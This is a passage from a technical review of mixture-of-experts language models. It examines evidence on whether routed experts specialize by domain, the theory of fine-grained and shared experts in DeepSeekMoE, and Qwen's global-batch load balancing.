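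The inference about what each expert has learned is based on which tokens are routed to it, and Muennighoff and colleagues disabled no experts in this analysis to check it. Experts that receive different tokens might still be interchangeable. For example, one might handle cause and effect in physics papers while another does the same in novels. Low co-activation doesn't rule this out, because two interchangeable experts with different router rows could split the tokens between them and never run together. A balancing loss encourages such a split.

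If an expert scores exactly 0% on a sample, deleting it cannot change the model's output on that sample, because the expert never ran, as Muennighoff and colleagues note when defining the measure. A score of 100% does not mean that deleting the expert would make the output worse, since the experts that take over its tokens may do the work equally well.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared earlier checkpoints with the final model and found that, after only 1% of pretraining, or about 20 billion tokens, up to about 60% of the router's top-eight choices already matched the final ones. The model presumably knew little at that point, so the router can't have been sending tokens to experts that already held the relevant knowledge. More likely, an early and perhaps fairly arbitrary division of tokens determined which experts went on to learn from which text. If so, some domain knowledge could well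 have ended up in particular experts, but a removal test would be needed to confirm it.

### The same few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three models, including OLMoE, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, they argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates regardless of the subject.

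They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's full set of probabilities at the last token, then averaged these over each domain's questions to rank the experts in each layer for that domain. They compared the top $k$ experts of different domains by Jaccard similarity. Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would score about 0.07.

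| Model | Routed experts, run per token | Average similarity | Lowest similarity | Average as experts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64, 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | about 7.5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 | about 5.6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128, 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | about 7.4 of 8 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which its designers meant to handle common work, but a committee still formed among its routed experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues started with the experts that were in the top $k$ for more than 80% of the domains, then kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. They report that committees capture most of the routing probability across domains and layers.

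Measuring only the last token could produce much of this overlap. MMLU prompts usually end with the same words, often "Answer:". If theirs did, the measured token was identical in all nine domains, and a token tends to activate many of the same experts in any context. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token of running text, so both results can hold for OLMoE. An expert might process the last token of every exam question and still have a strong preference for arXiv.

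The averaging also hides narrow specialists. The biomedical domain combines virology with anatomy, nutrition, aging and several other subjects, so an expert that ran only on virology questions would barely affect the average. Virology is the sort of subject a developer might want to remove.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that balancing losses may work against the model's natural tendency to centralize on a few experts, and so waste computation. The evidence for this is thin, because balancing evens out load over all tokens, and the last tokens of exam questions are a tiny fraction of them. A few experts can dominate on those tokens while the overall load stays even.

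They also allow for some specialization. From a qualitative analysis, they conclude that committee members handle the structure of reasoning and syntax, while experts outside the committee handle knowledge of particular domains. Their procedure admits a domain only if the routing vectors of its questions are closer to each other than to those of other domains, as measured by a silhouette score. So the probabilities carry information about the domain, though the highest-ranked experts are mostly the same across domains. If this is correct, someone searching for removable knowledge should look among the lower-ranked experts.

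### How much the lower-ranked experts contribute

*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) applied OLMoE's measure to DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and runs six of them for each token, plus two shared experts. The baseline is therefore 6/64 (9.4%). On English text, French questions and school mathematics problems, only a few experts ran much more often than the baseline, and most showed little activity specific to any domain. They report that very few experts handle over half of the routing decisions in each domain.

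Chaudhari and colleagues then asked how much each of the six experts matters. They added only the top-ranked expert's output to the token's running vector, known as the residual stream, and compared the result with the vector after all six outputs. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, reached 0.95 in some layers. The two vectors also gave nearly the same predictions under the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector from the middle of the model directly into a prediction of the next token. With one expert instead of six, perplexity rose by about 5%.

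The cosine figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 3 and two experts write outputs of length 1, at right angles to the stream and to each other. The outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding each to the stream gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 9/10. The perplexity result is more informative because it measures the effect on prediction, though DeepSeekMoE's shared experts presumably kept running and may have limited the increase in perplexity.

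The top-ranked expert changes from token to token, so the result also doesn't mean that one expert per layer could handle every token, despite the paper's subtitle, "An Expert Is All You Need". OLMoE's measure counts an expert ranked eighth the same as one ranked first, but in DeepSeekMoE the lower-ranked experts add little to the prediction. An expert could therefore score highly on a domain while contributing almost nothing to it. Muennighoff and colleagues produced a version that counts only the first choice, which avoids this problem but still doesn't measure the size or content of the expert's output.

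Chaudhari and colleagues leave the localization of knowledge to future work. Lowering the number of experts per token from six to one tests whether the model needs several experts at once. Testing whether the model's French depends on the French-leaning experts would require removing those experts.

### What a linear router can respond to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ask why routing preferences arise at all. Their argument starts from the fact that the router is a linear map. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the vectors of two tokens at some layer, the difference between their scores is

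$$W_r x_a - W_r x_b = W_r (x_a - x_b)$$

so the router responds only to the difference between the vectors. The length of the right-hand side cannot exceed the length of $x_a - x_b$ times the largest factor by which $W_r$ can stretch any vector. Two tokens with nearly equal vectors must therefore receive nearly equal scores, and will mostly run the same experts. (An expert close to the cutoff can still drop out after a small change.)

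This bound is loose, because $W_r$ might stretch vectors most in directions in which real text hardly varies. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tighten it with a projection $\Pi$ that keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most:

$$\|W_r(x_a - x_b)\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_a - x_b)\| + \|W_r(I-\Pi)(x_a - x_b)\|$$

The last term covers the directions that the projection leaves out, so it is small if they account for little of the variation. The factor $\|W_r\Pi\|$ measures how strongly the router responds to the directions that matter in real text.

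Domain preference arises because texts from different domains produce different vectors and so use different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked this in the middle layers of five models, using 100 sequences of general web text and 100 of mathematical web text. Sequences with similar average vectors used similar experts, and pairs of sequences from different datasets had less similar vectors than pairs from the same dataset.

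The abstract describes similarity between hidden states, the vectors the router reads, as both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity in expert use. Only sufficiency follows from the bound. A router with 64 rows that reads vectors of 2,048 entries ignores at least 1,984 independent directions, so two tokens can differ by any amount in those directions and still get the same scores. This matches the experiments, in which tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, and tokens with different ones sometimes did too.

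Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick consider specialization necessary for a model to use its parameters efficiently, because a router that sends every input to the same experts wastes the rest. They dispute that the routing mechanism creates specialization by itself, and that the patterns of specialization should match human categories. The bound would hold for a model with a perfect virology expert and for one whose experts divide text at random, as long as both have linear routers.

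Even as an account of the cause, it understates the router's role. If vectors vary in two directions, one for subject and one for grammatical role, a router whose rows differ along the first will separate law from medicine, while a router given the same vectors but with rows that differ along the second will separate nouns from verbs. Training determines the rows of $W_r$ along with everything else. The bound also doesn't cover what each expert computes after it receives its tokens, which determines whether an expert holds knowledge the others lack.

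Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's second result shows that the router's choice of directions matters. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a common part $\mu$ and a part specific to that token. If $\mu$ raises one expert's score, it does so for every token and overloads that expert. A balancing loss therefore pushes the router to let $\mu$ add the same amount to every expert's score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The router learns to ignore whatever its tokens have in common. If a batch came from a single subject, the router would learn to ignore that subject. They offer this as a possible reason why balancing over small batches can erase specialization.

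They proved this for a simplified loss and found partial support in trained models. In gpt-oss-20b, which they assume was trained with a balancing loss, vectors grew more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, and the router responded weakly to the shared direction. The router in Trinity-Mini, which its developers balanced without a loss, did not suppress the shared direction. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimizer, and its vectors did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

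### Prompts, answers and authors

Several of their experiments are evidence against inferring expert roles from short prompts, as the committee study does. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from a difficult academic exam and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them. The patterns of expert use diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question.

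Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by how often they ran on a single hand-written paragraph. Prediction error on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when they included the model's answers. They suspect that gpt-oss's structured way of starting its replies causes the convergence, because the convergence was weaker without the chat formatting and absent from a comparable model that does not reason at length. More generally, they propose that standing committees arise because the shared experts reflect information common to the inputs, such as the syntax of the test questions.

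In another experiment, they ran 60 models' solutions to 30 contest mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. Two solutions shared about 60% of these experts whether they were by different models to the same problem or by the same model to different problems. The model that wrote a solution apparently affected routing about as much as the problem did. This shows that routing is a poor guide to the particular problem, but because every text was a mathematics solution, it doesn't contradict a preference for mathematics over, say, law.

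### How far models differ

Comparing models from different laboratories requires a common set of texts and a measure that accounts for the number of experts. In *DBES*, a preprint from May, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran five models on nine test sets covering mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance, code and mixed academic questions. They recorded how the models routed the tokens they generated, up to 1,024 per answer.

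Their aim was to separate even use from specialization, and two of their metrics do much of this work. The first, routing specialization, measures how far expert use within one domain departs from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over layers:

$$S_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{l,i}\,\ln\!\left(N q_{l,i}\right)$$

Here $q_{l,i}$ is expert $i$'s share of all expert use in layer $l$, $N$ is the number of experts and $L$ is the number of layers. The first metric is 0 if the experts in each layer are used equally. The second metric, domain isolation, is one minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's pattern of expert use and those of the other domains.

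A layer with two experts and equal amounts of law and medicine shows why both metrics are necessary. If one expert takes all the law and the other all the medicine, the overall load is even, specialization is high and isolation is 1. If one expert takes everything, specialization is also high but isolation is 0, so specialization alone does not distinguish these two cases. If each expert takes half of both domains, the overall load is even, as in the first case, but both metrics are 0.

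The table gives averages over the nine test sets. The last column shows what share of a layer's experts would give the same specialization score if the model used those experts equally and never used the rest. This conversion assumes that the score uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Routed experts, run per token | Specialization | Isolation | Equivalent share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 128, 8 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 50% |
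| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 128, 8 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 128, 8 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 47% |
| GLM-4.6 | 160, 8 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256, 8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 79% |

The Qwen models use their experts much more unevenly within a domain than GLM-4.6 or DeepSeek-R1, and their domains overlap less. The gap is even wider in medicine, where Qwen3-30B-Thinking scores 1.09 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.31. Results from one model therefore can't easily support a general claim that mixture-of-experts models do or don't specialize by domain. The comparison can't identify the cause, because the models differ in data, balancing, size and the use of shared experts.

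The two Qwen3-30B models have the same architecture, but the version trained to reason at length has higher specialization and lower isolation. One possible explanation is that reasoning text is similar in every domain ("wait", "let me check") and concentrates use on experts that all domains share. This pattern would resemble the standing committee, and a higher specialization score could then accompany weaker separation between subjects.

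The other metrics are less convincing. The routing stiffness score multiplies the router's probabilities by random signs and averages the result. For a fixed router, the true average is zero, so any nonzero estimate is sampling noise. The reported values halve each time the sample doubles, from 0.00004 with 500 samples to 0.00001 with 2,000, but Wang, Lu and colleagues interpret these small values as evidence of specialization. A more useful metric records how often at least one expert runs on several tokens in a row. In Qwen3-235B this happened in about 3% of five-token windows, compared with the 0.09% expected if the choices at each token were independent.

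All of these metrics come from routing decisions, so they can separate even overall use from domain preference, but they don't measure function. Wang, Lu and colleagues try to test function by intervening on routing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on medical and legal text with an extra term that steered tokens towards experts the metrics had picked out, and report that accuracy on those tasks rose from 66% to 94.48%. They describe this as an absolute gain of 42.8%, although the difference is 28.5 percentage points. They also compare the result with the model before fine-tuning, rather than with a model fine-tuned in the same way without the steering term. Training on several billion tokens of medical and legal text would probably improve accuracy on those tasks even without steering.

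## DeepSeekMoE: smaller experts and shared experts

In the models covered so far, any specialization among the experts was a by-product of training for good predictions. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek tried to produce it deliberately. They changed the layer in two ways so that each expert would acquire "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". The paper came out in January 2024, eight months before OLMoE, and most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 adopted both changes.

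Dai and colleagues start from two problems with layers of 8 or 16 large experts. With so few experts, each receives tokens about very different things and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights, which they call knowledge hybridity. The second problem is redundancy, since tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge and several experts learn it separately. Smaller experts are meant to reduce hybridity, and shared experts are meant to reduce redundancy.

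### Splitting experts at equal cost

Dai and colleagues start from a layer with $N$ experts that runs $K$ of them per token. They split each expert into $m$ smaller ones by dividing the length of its intermediate vector by $m$, and run $mK$ experts per token instead of $K$. The number of weights in a feed-forward network is proportional to that length, so the $mN$ small experts have as many weights as the $N$ large ones, and running $mK$ small experts takes as much compute as running $K$ large ones. The layer's equation stays the same, except that the set $\mathcal{T}$ of chosen experts now contains the $mK$ highest-scoring of $mN$.

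The argument for splitting experts into smaller ones is that it gives the router more combinations to choose from. With 16 experts and two per token, the router can choose among 120 pairs. If each expert is split into four, it chooses 8 of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. For a token in a French sentence about enzymes, two large experts would have to cover French grammar, biochemistry and everything else the token needs, while a router that picks eight small ones could, in principle, choose a separate expert for each.

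Splitting does not reduce the share of tokens that each expert handles, though. Under an even load, that share is $K/N$ before the split and $mK/mN = K/N$ after it, so each of the 64 small experts still processes 12.5% of tokens, as each of the 16 large ones did. A small expert has fewer weights and can be combined with more experts, but the balancing loss pushes it toward as wide a mixture of tokens as before. Experts in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 have small quotas of around 2% because those models run a smaller fraction of their experts, which is a separate design choice.

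Dai and colleagues tested the idea on small nine-layer models with about 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active, trained on 100 billion tokens. Splitting 16 experts into 32 and then 64 improved overall performance at each step. Muennighoff and colleagues later found that splitting experts also helped their models, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 experts with one active to 32 with four active improved scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, by about 10% after some 130 billion tokens. Moving to 64 with eight active added only 1–2%. Very small experts also use hardware less efficiently, which is why Dai and colleagues stopped at 64 in their 16-billion-parameter model.

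### Experts that always run

The second change sets aside $K_s$ experts that process every token without consulting the router. To keep the cost constant, the router then picks $K_s$ fewer experts from those that remain:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ contains the $mK - K_s$ highest-scoring of the $mN - K_s$ routed experts. With $N = 16$ and $K = 2$, the three designs compare as follows:

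| Design | Shared | Routed experts | Routed experts run per token | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 16 | 2 | 120 |
| Split, $m = 4$ | 0 | 64 | 8 | 4,426,165,368 |
| Split, $m = 4$, with $K_s = 1$ | 1 | 63 | 7 | 553,270,671 |

If the shared expert learns what every token needs, such as basic grammar, the routed experts don't need to learn it again and can use their weights for what is specific to the tokens they receive. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier engineering design as the prototype for the shared expert, and their contribution was to use it to encourage specialization.

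A shared expert can also run on every token without penalty, because the balancing loss counts only routed experts. In a layer that runs 8 of 64 routed experts, one that ran on every token would have eight times its even share of the load, and the loss would push that load back down. Dai and colleagues also weakened the balancing loss. In the 16-billion-parameter model they gave it a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the usual value, because a larger weight did not speed up training and made the model worse. For models spread over several devices, they propose a stronger loss to balance the load between devices and a weak one to balance it between individual experts, so two experts on the same device could receive very different numbers of tokens.

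At equal size and compute, the full design beat GShard, an earlier design that runs two of 16 large experts. Its loss on the Pile was 1.808, against 1.867 for GShard (the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better). The gap was larger on questions that require recalling facts, with 16.6% correct on TriviaQA against 10.2%. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match the loss of 1.808. A model that ran all its expert weights on every token, eight times as many as DeepSeekMoE ran, reached 1.806. If the experts duplicated less, they would be expected to store more facts in the same number of weights, but the weights could also be better used in other ways, so Dai and colleagues tested redundancy directly.

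### Disabling the preferred experts

For each token, Dai and colleagues masked a fraction of the experts with the highest routing probabilities and let the router choose the usual number from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with the enlarged GShard model because both have the same loss when nothing is masked. As the masked fraction grew, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster. They conclude that its routed experts are harder to replace and therefore less redundant.

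Unlike the routing counts in OLMoE and Mixtral, this experiment measures the effect of removing an expert, and it supports the claim that experts have distinct functions. However, the enlarged GShard model has 2.83 billion expert parameters and DeepSeekMoE has 1.89 billion, so GShard may be less affected by masking partly because it has more spare capacity.

The mask also gives the replacement experts smaller weights in the sum, regardless of what they have learned, because they have lower routing probabilities, unless the masked model recomputes those probabilities. Some of the rise in loss could therefore come from a smaller output. This effect would be strongest in a model whose router concentrates its probability on a few experts.

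A more basic limit, for anyone interested in removing knowledge, is that the test masks different experts for different tokens. If the router ranks expert 12 highest for a comma, the test disables expert 12 for that comma, but the next word can still use it. The experiment shows that the model does worse when tokens lose their top-ranked experts, which would be true whether the experts specialized by punctuation, verb tense or subject. Testing whether a domain can be removed would require disabling one fixed set of experts for all text.

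Dai and colleagues also report only the loss over the whole Pile test set, without separate figures for medical abstracts or code. Later routing analyses of DeepSeekMoE by Chaudhari and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues give little reason to expect its experts to divide cleanly by subject.

### Removing the shared expert

Dai and colleagues then disabled the shared expert, which holds about 1/64 of the expert weights in each layer, and ran one more routed expert in its place to keep the computation constant. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so perplexity nearly doubled, from about 6 to about 11. An ordinary dense model with a tenth of the parameters did better, with a loss of 2.060.

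They infer that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack. The trained model clearly needs the shared expert, but the result does not establish what that expert does. Every other weight was trained with the shared expert's output present, and that output enters the sum at full strength, while the router's probabilities scale down the routed experts' outputs. Removing any component with these properties would probably cause severe damage, even if it only kept the vectors at a suitable length. Training a model from scratch without a shared expert would better test whether routed experts could do the same work.

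The model was much less sensitive to losing each token's lowest-ranked routed experts. With four routed experts per token instead of seven, its loss rose by roughly 0.06, to about the same as GShard's. This fits the finding by Chaudhari and colleagues that the top-ranked expert accounts for most of the routed experts' effect. Dai and colleagues also trained a new model that ran only three routed experts and the shared one. It used half of GShard's active expert weights and still outperformed it.

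### Do shared experts help?

Dai and colleagues found that adding a shared expert to the GShard design improved most benchmarks. The number of shared experts mattered little. In models with 64 experts in total, the loss was 1.808 with one shared expert, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. But they did not report a 64-expert model with no shared expert, so their evidence that sharing itself helps comes from the version with 16 large experts.

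Muennighoff and colleagues ran the comparison with smaller experts and found no benefit from a shared expert. One model had 32 routed experts and activated four per token. The other had one shared expert and 31 routed experts, and activated three of the routed experts per token. Both had the same number of total and active parameters. The model with the shared expert performed similarly but slightly worse, and OLMoE does not use a shared expert.

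Their explanation is that a shared expert makes the router less flexible. It cuts the number of combinations from 35,960 to 4,495, which eliminates almost 90% of them. The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is weak. Turning one of $n$ routed experts into a shared one leaves

$$\binom{n-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} = \frac{k}{n}$$

of the combinations, where $k$ is the number of experts that run per token, including the shared one. For 4 of 32, that is one eighth. When Dai and colleagues added a shared expert to GShard, which runs 2 of 16, it was also one eighth, from 120 combinations down to 15, and there the model improved. The same proportional loss accompanied a gain in one laboratory and a slight decline in the other.

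In OLMoE's own experiment on expert size, going from 4 of 32 experts to 8 of 64 multiplied the number of possible combinations by about 123,000 and improved results by 1–2%, so dividing that number by eight should hardly matter. More likely, the effect of a shared expert is small and depends on details such as the data, the expert size and the balancing, so a single training run can show either a gain or a loss.

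Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in experts that run very often or even always, but they would prefer the model to learn which experts these should be, and they say the balancing loss makes this difficult. Wang, Xu and colleagues reported a "standing committee" in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which suggests that some routed experts do common work even though the model also has two shared experts, at least on the last tokens of exam questions.

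EMO, which Wang and colleagues trained on OLMoE's data with a modified version of OLMoE's recipe, brought back the shared expert. To test the shared expert's effect, they compared two models trained with each document restricted to a pool of 32 experts. One had 128 routed experts, and the other had 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU with only some of the experts kept for each group of subjects, and with all 128 kept.

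| Model | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared expert | 30.2 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| One shared expert | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| No shared expert, after fine-tuning | 31.7 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| One shared expert, after fine-tuning | 31.7 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 37.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a shared expert improves performance, in line with DeepSeekMoE. Their results support this only for the full model before fine-tuning, where accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points with every smaller subset, and fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences. The gain also appeared outside the model's training conditions, since both versions had learned to use 32 experts per document and scored worse with all 128 than with 32.

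These results give no sign that a shared expert helps small subsets most, as might be expected if it supplied the common knowledge that a few specialists lack. However, they come from an unusual training method, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Their ordinary baseline, which has a shared expert, roughly matched OLMoE after a fifth of the training tokens. But it also differs from OLMoE in normalization, balancing and number of experts, so this result doesn't show that the shared expert helped.

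### Theory of small experts

*The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) proves that the number of expert combinations limits what a layer can compute. In the simplest case of the proof, each expert outputs a fixed vector, whatever the token. The layer's output is then the sum of the chosen vectors, so a layer that runs 2 of 16 experts can produce at most 120 different outputs, while one that runs 8 of 64 can produce more than four billion. The router divides the space of possible tokens into regions, one for each combination. With suitable routing rows and fixed vectors, many of these regions have similar probability and most of their outputs are far apart. A layer with far fewer combinations must then give the same output to regions that need different ones.

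They extend the argument to experts that are ordinary feed-forward networks. Let one layer run $k$ of $m$ experts and another run $k'$ of $m'$, with equally many active parameters. If

$$\binom{m'}{k'} < c \binom{m}{k}^{0.99}$$

for some small constant $c$, the first layer can compute at least one function that the second cannot approximate. The second layer's average squared error is always at least a fixed fraction of the function's average squared size. They estimate that a layer that ran one expert per token would need on the order of $10^{14}$ experts to match one like DeepSeek-V3's, which runs 8 of 256. They call this heuristic, since they never calculate $c$.

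The proof assumes that token vectors follow a Gaussian distribution or are spread evenly through a ball, and that the chosen experts have equal weights. It also requires fewer active neurons (entries in the intermediate vectors of the experts that run) than there are entries in the token's vector. OLMoE is far outside that range, with 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 active neurons and vectors of 2,048 entries. The theorem also covers only what a layer could compute, not whether training would find it. In the experiments, models learned to imitate randomly generated layers that ran 8 of 16 experts, but only if the models ran at least eight experts themselves. Models that ran fewer failed even with 16 times as many total parameters. Randomly generated layers use their many combinations of experts by construction, but language may not need billions of combinations.

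An example in the paper connects this to removing knowledge. Suppose a model must answer questions on mathematics, biology and business in English, French and Korean. If it runs one expert per question, it needs nine, one for each combination of subject and language. If it runs two, it needs only six, three for subjects and three for languages. Deleting biology then means finding one expert instead of three. Small experts could therefore make a subject easier to remove, if the model divides its work by subject. The theorem does not favour that division. The six experts could just as well correspond to patterns that have no names, with biology spread over all of them, so that deleting any one would slightly damage everything.

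### Theory of shared experts

For shared experts, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from September, offer a reason why sharing could help even if it adds nothing to what a model can represent. They divide the inputs into two fixed regions, $\mathcal{X}_1$ and $\mathcal{X}_2$, with one routed expert each, and assume that the function to learn is the sum of a common part and a local part:

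$$f_0(x) = f_S(x) + f_{R,j}(x) \quad \text{for } x \in \mathcal{X}_j$$

If a shared expert learns $f_S$, each routed expert has to learn only its local part instead of the whole sum. If the regions were English and French text and the common part were arithmetic, routed experts without a shared expert would each have to learn arithmetic separately, from their own region's data. Large enough routed experts could represent the same function without a shared expert, so the benefit is more efficient learning from limited data. He and colleagues add that the common part must suit the shared learner better than it suits the routed ones, though it need not be simpler than the local parts. This condition may hold to different degrees in different models, which makes the mixed experimental results less surprising.

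They hold the routing fixed and do not analyse the joint training of router and experts, which determines what each expert does in a real model. Their formula also allows many divisions of the same function, because moving any piece of knowledge out of both local parts and into the common part leaves the sum unchanged. So accurate predictions do not guarantee that the shared expert holds only common knowledge. A shared expert could learn some virology if that reduced the prediction error, and DeepSeekMoE's jump in loss shows how much deleting a shared expert to remove that knowledge would harm the model. Unlearning a subject would therefore depend on how much of it the shared expert had absorbed. The DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and EMO ablations did not measure this, since they tested the effect of a shared expert on overall loss and benchmark scores.

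## Qwen's balancing experiments: the batch over which load is evened out

The load-balancing loss depends on how often the router uses each expert, but its formula doesn't specify how much text to count over. A developer can count over one document, the few documents on one device (a micro-batch), or everything the model reads between two weight updates (a global batch). Most open-source training frameworks count over the micro-batch, according to *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, think this partly explains why Mixtral and OpenMoE routed by token and hardly at all by subject.

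### A micro-batch of nothing but code

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token, splitting code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and prose evenly between experts 3 and 4. If the router's average probabilities equal the shares of tokens, a micro-batch of pure code gives shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the balancing loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Spreading the same code evenly over all four experts would lower the loss to 1. In a batch that is half code and half prose, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the loss is 1 even though each expert still specializes in code or prose.

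| Routing | Code micro-batch | Prose micro-batch | Average of the two | Both counted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts for code, two for prose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All four experts for everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss's derivative with respect to expert $i$'s routing probability is $N f_i$. On the code micro-batch, this is 2 for each code expert and 0 for each prose expert, so training moves code away from the experts that have learned it. When the developer counts load over both halves together, the derivative is 1 for every expert. Because the probabilities always sum to one, an equal push on all of them changes nothing, and the loss does not disturb the division by subject.

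A micro-batch of pure code is realistic. Qiu and colleagues explain that a micro-batch for a large model usually contains a handful of sequences and at most several thousand tokens, and that developers often fill it from a single domain to control the overall mix of domains.

### Counting over the whole batch

Let $f_i^j$ and $P_i^j$ be expert $i$'s share of tokens and average probability on device $j$, with $G$ devices in all. The usual implementation computes the loss on each device and averages the results:

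$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^j P_i^j$$

Qiu and colleagues replace each device's own share with the share over all devices, $\bar f_i$:

$$L_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i P_i^j = N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar f_i \bar P_i$$

The second equality holds because $\bar f_i$ is the same on every device, so averaging over devices only averages the probabilities. The devices therefore need to exchange only one number per expert and don't need to share their probabilities. Qiu and colleagues note that Microsoft's GRIN model had already used the same synchronization, though without a separate test of its effect.

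Many developers have too few machines to process a global batch at once, so they process it in pieces and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In this case, Qiu and colleagues keep a running count of each expert's tokens across the pieces, compute the shares from the count so far, and reset the count after the update. The estimate of the global shares is rough for the first piece and becomes exact by the last.

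They trained models of three sizes with this loss and with the usual one. The smallest had 3.4 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, and 64 experts per layer. The others had 15 billion and 43 billion parameters, with 160 experts per layer each. All the models used four routed experts per token and four shared experts, and they processed every token, with no cap on how many an expert could take. Perplexity in the table is an average over held-out texts from eight domains, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

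| Model, training tokens | Sequences balanced over | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.17 → 8.04 |
| 3.4B, 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 7.35 → 7.20 |
| 15B, 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.78 → 5.60 |
| 43B, 120 billion | 8 → 128, with running count | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

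Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3% in every pair. The benchmark scores are noisier. In the smallest model, for instance, balancing over 128 sequences gave a higher GSM8K score (28.8) than balancing over 512. Still, balancing over eight sequences instead of two helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, which takes 50% more computation in the experts.

Counting more tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load, which could have produced the gain without any change in specialization. Qiu and colleagues tested this by estimating the shares from a random, micro-batch-sized sample of the tokens in the global batch. This kept the noise of a micro-batch while including the global batch's variety of subjects. Perplexity was 7.214 with this sample, against 7.383 for micro-batch balancing over two sequences and 7.198 for global balancing, so the mixture of subjects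 accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. This fits the argument by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick that a balanced router learns to ignore whatever its batch has in common.

Weakening the micro-batch loss did not work as well as balancing load globally. When Qiu and colleagues cut the loss weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and 0.001, perplexity stayed between 8.15 and 8.17, while global balancing at the full weight reached 8.04.

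### Which experts run on code, mathematics and literature

Qiu and colleagues then recorded how often each expert ran on held-out code, mathematics and English literature. With micro-batch balancing, the experts ran about equally often on literature. A few ran slightly more often on code and mathematics, but none ran on more than 15% of tokens. With global balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Under an even split, each expert would run on about 6% of tokens in the smallest model and 2.5% in the larger ones, so these experts ran at least three times that often.

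Chinese general text, law and literature shared many busy experts, which barely overlapped with the busy experts for code. General English had few experts that stood out. The Chinese result supports Zoph and colleagues, who attributed the lack of single-language experts in ST-MoE to balancing. But a router that reacted only to token identity would also produce "Chinese experts", as OpenMoE's did. Qiu and colleagues did not compare the same token across domains, and they acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on selection frequency, without more rigorous validation.

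They also added up the router's probabilities for the four experts it chose. The sum was higher under global balancing in every layer, and highest in domains where a few experts processed a large share of the tokens. Since the balancing loss pushes the probabilities towards equality, they take the higher sums as a sign that the prediction loss had more influence over the routing.

### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

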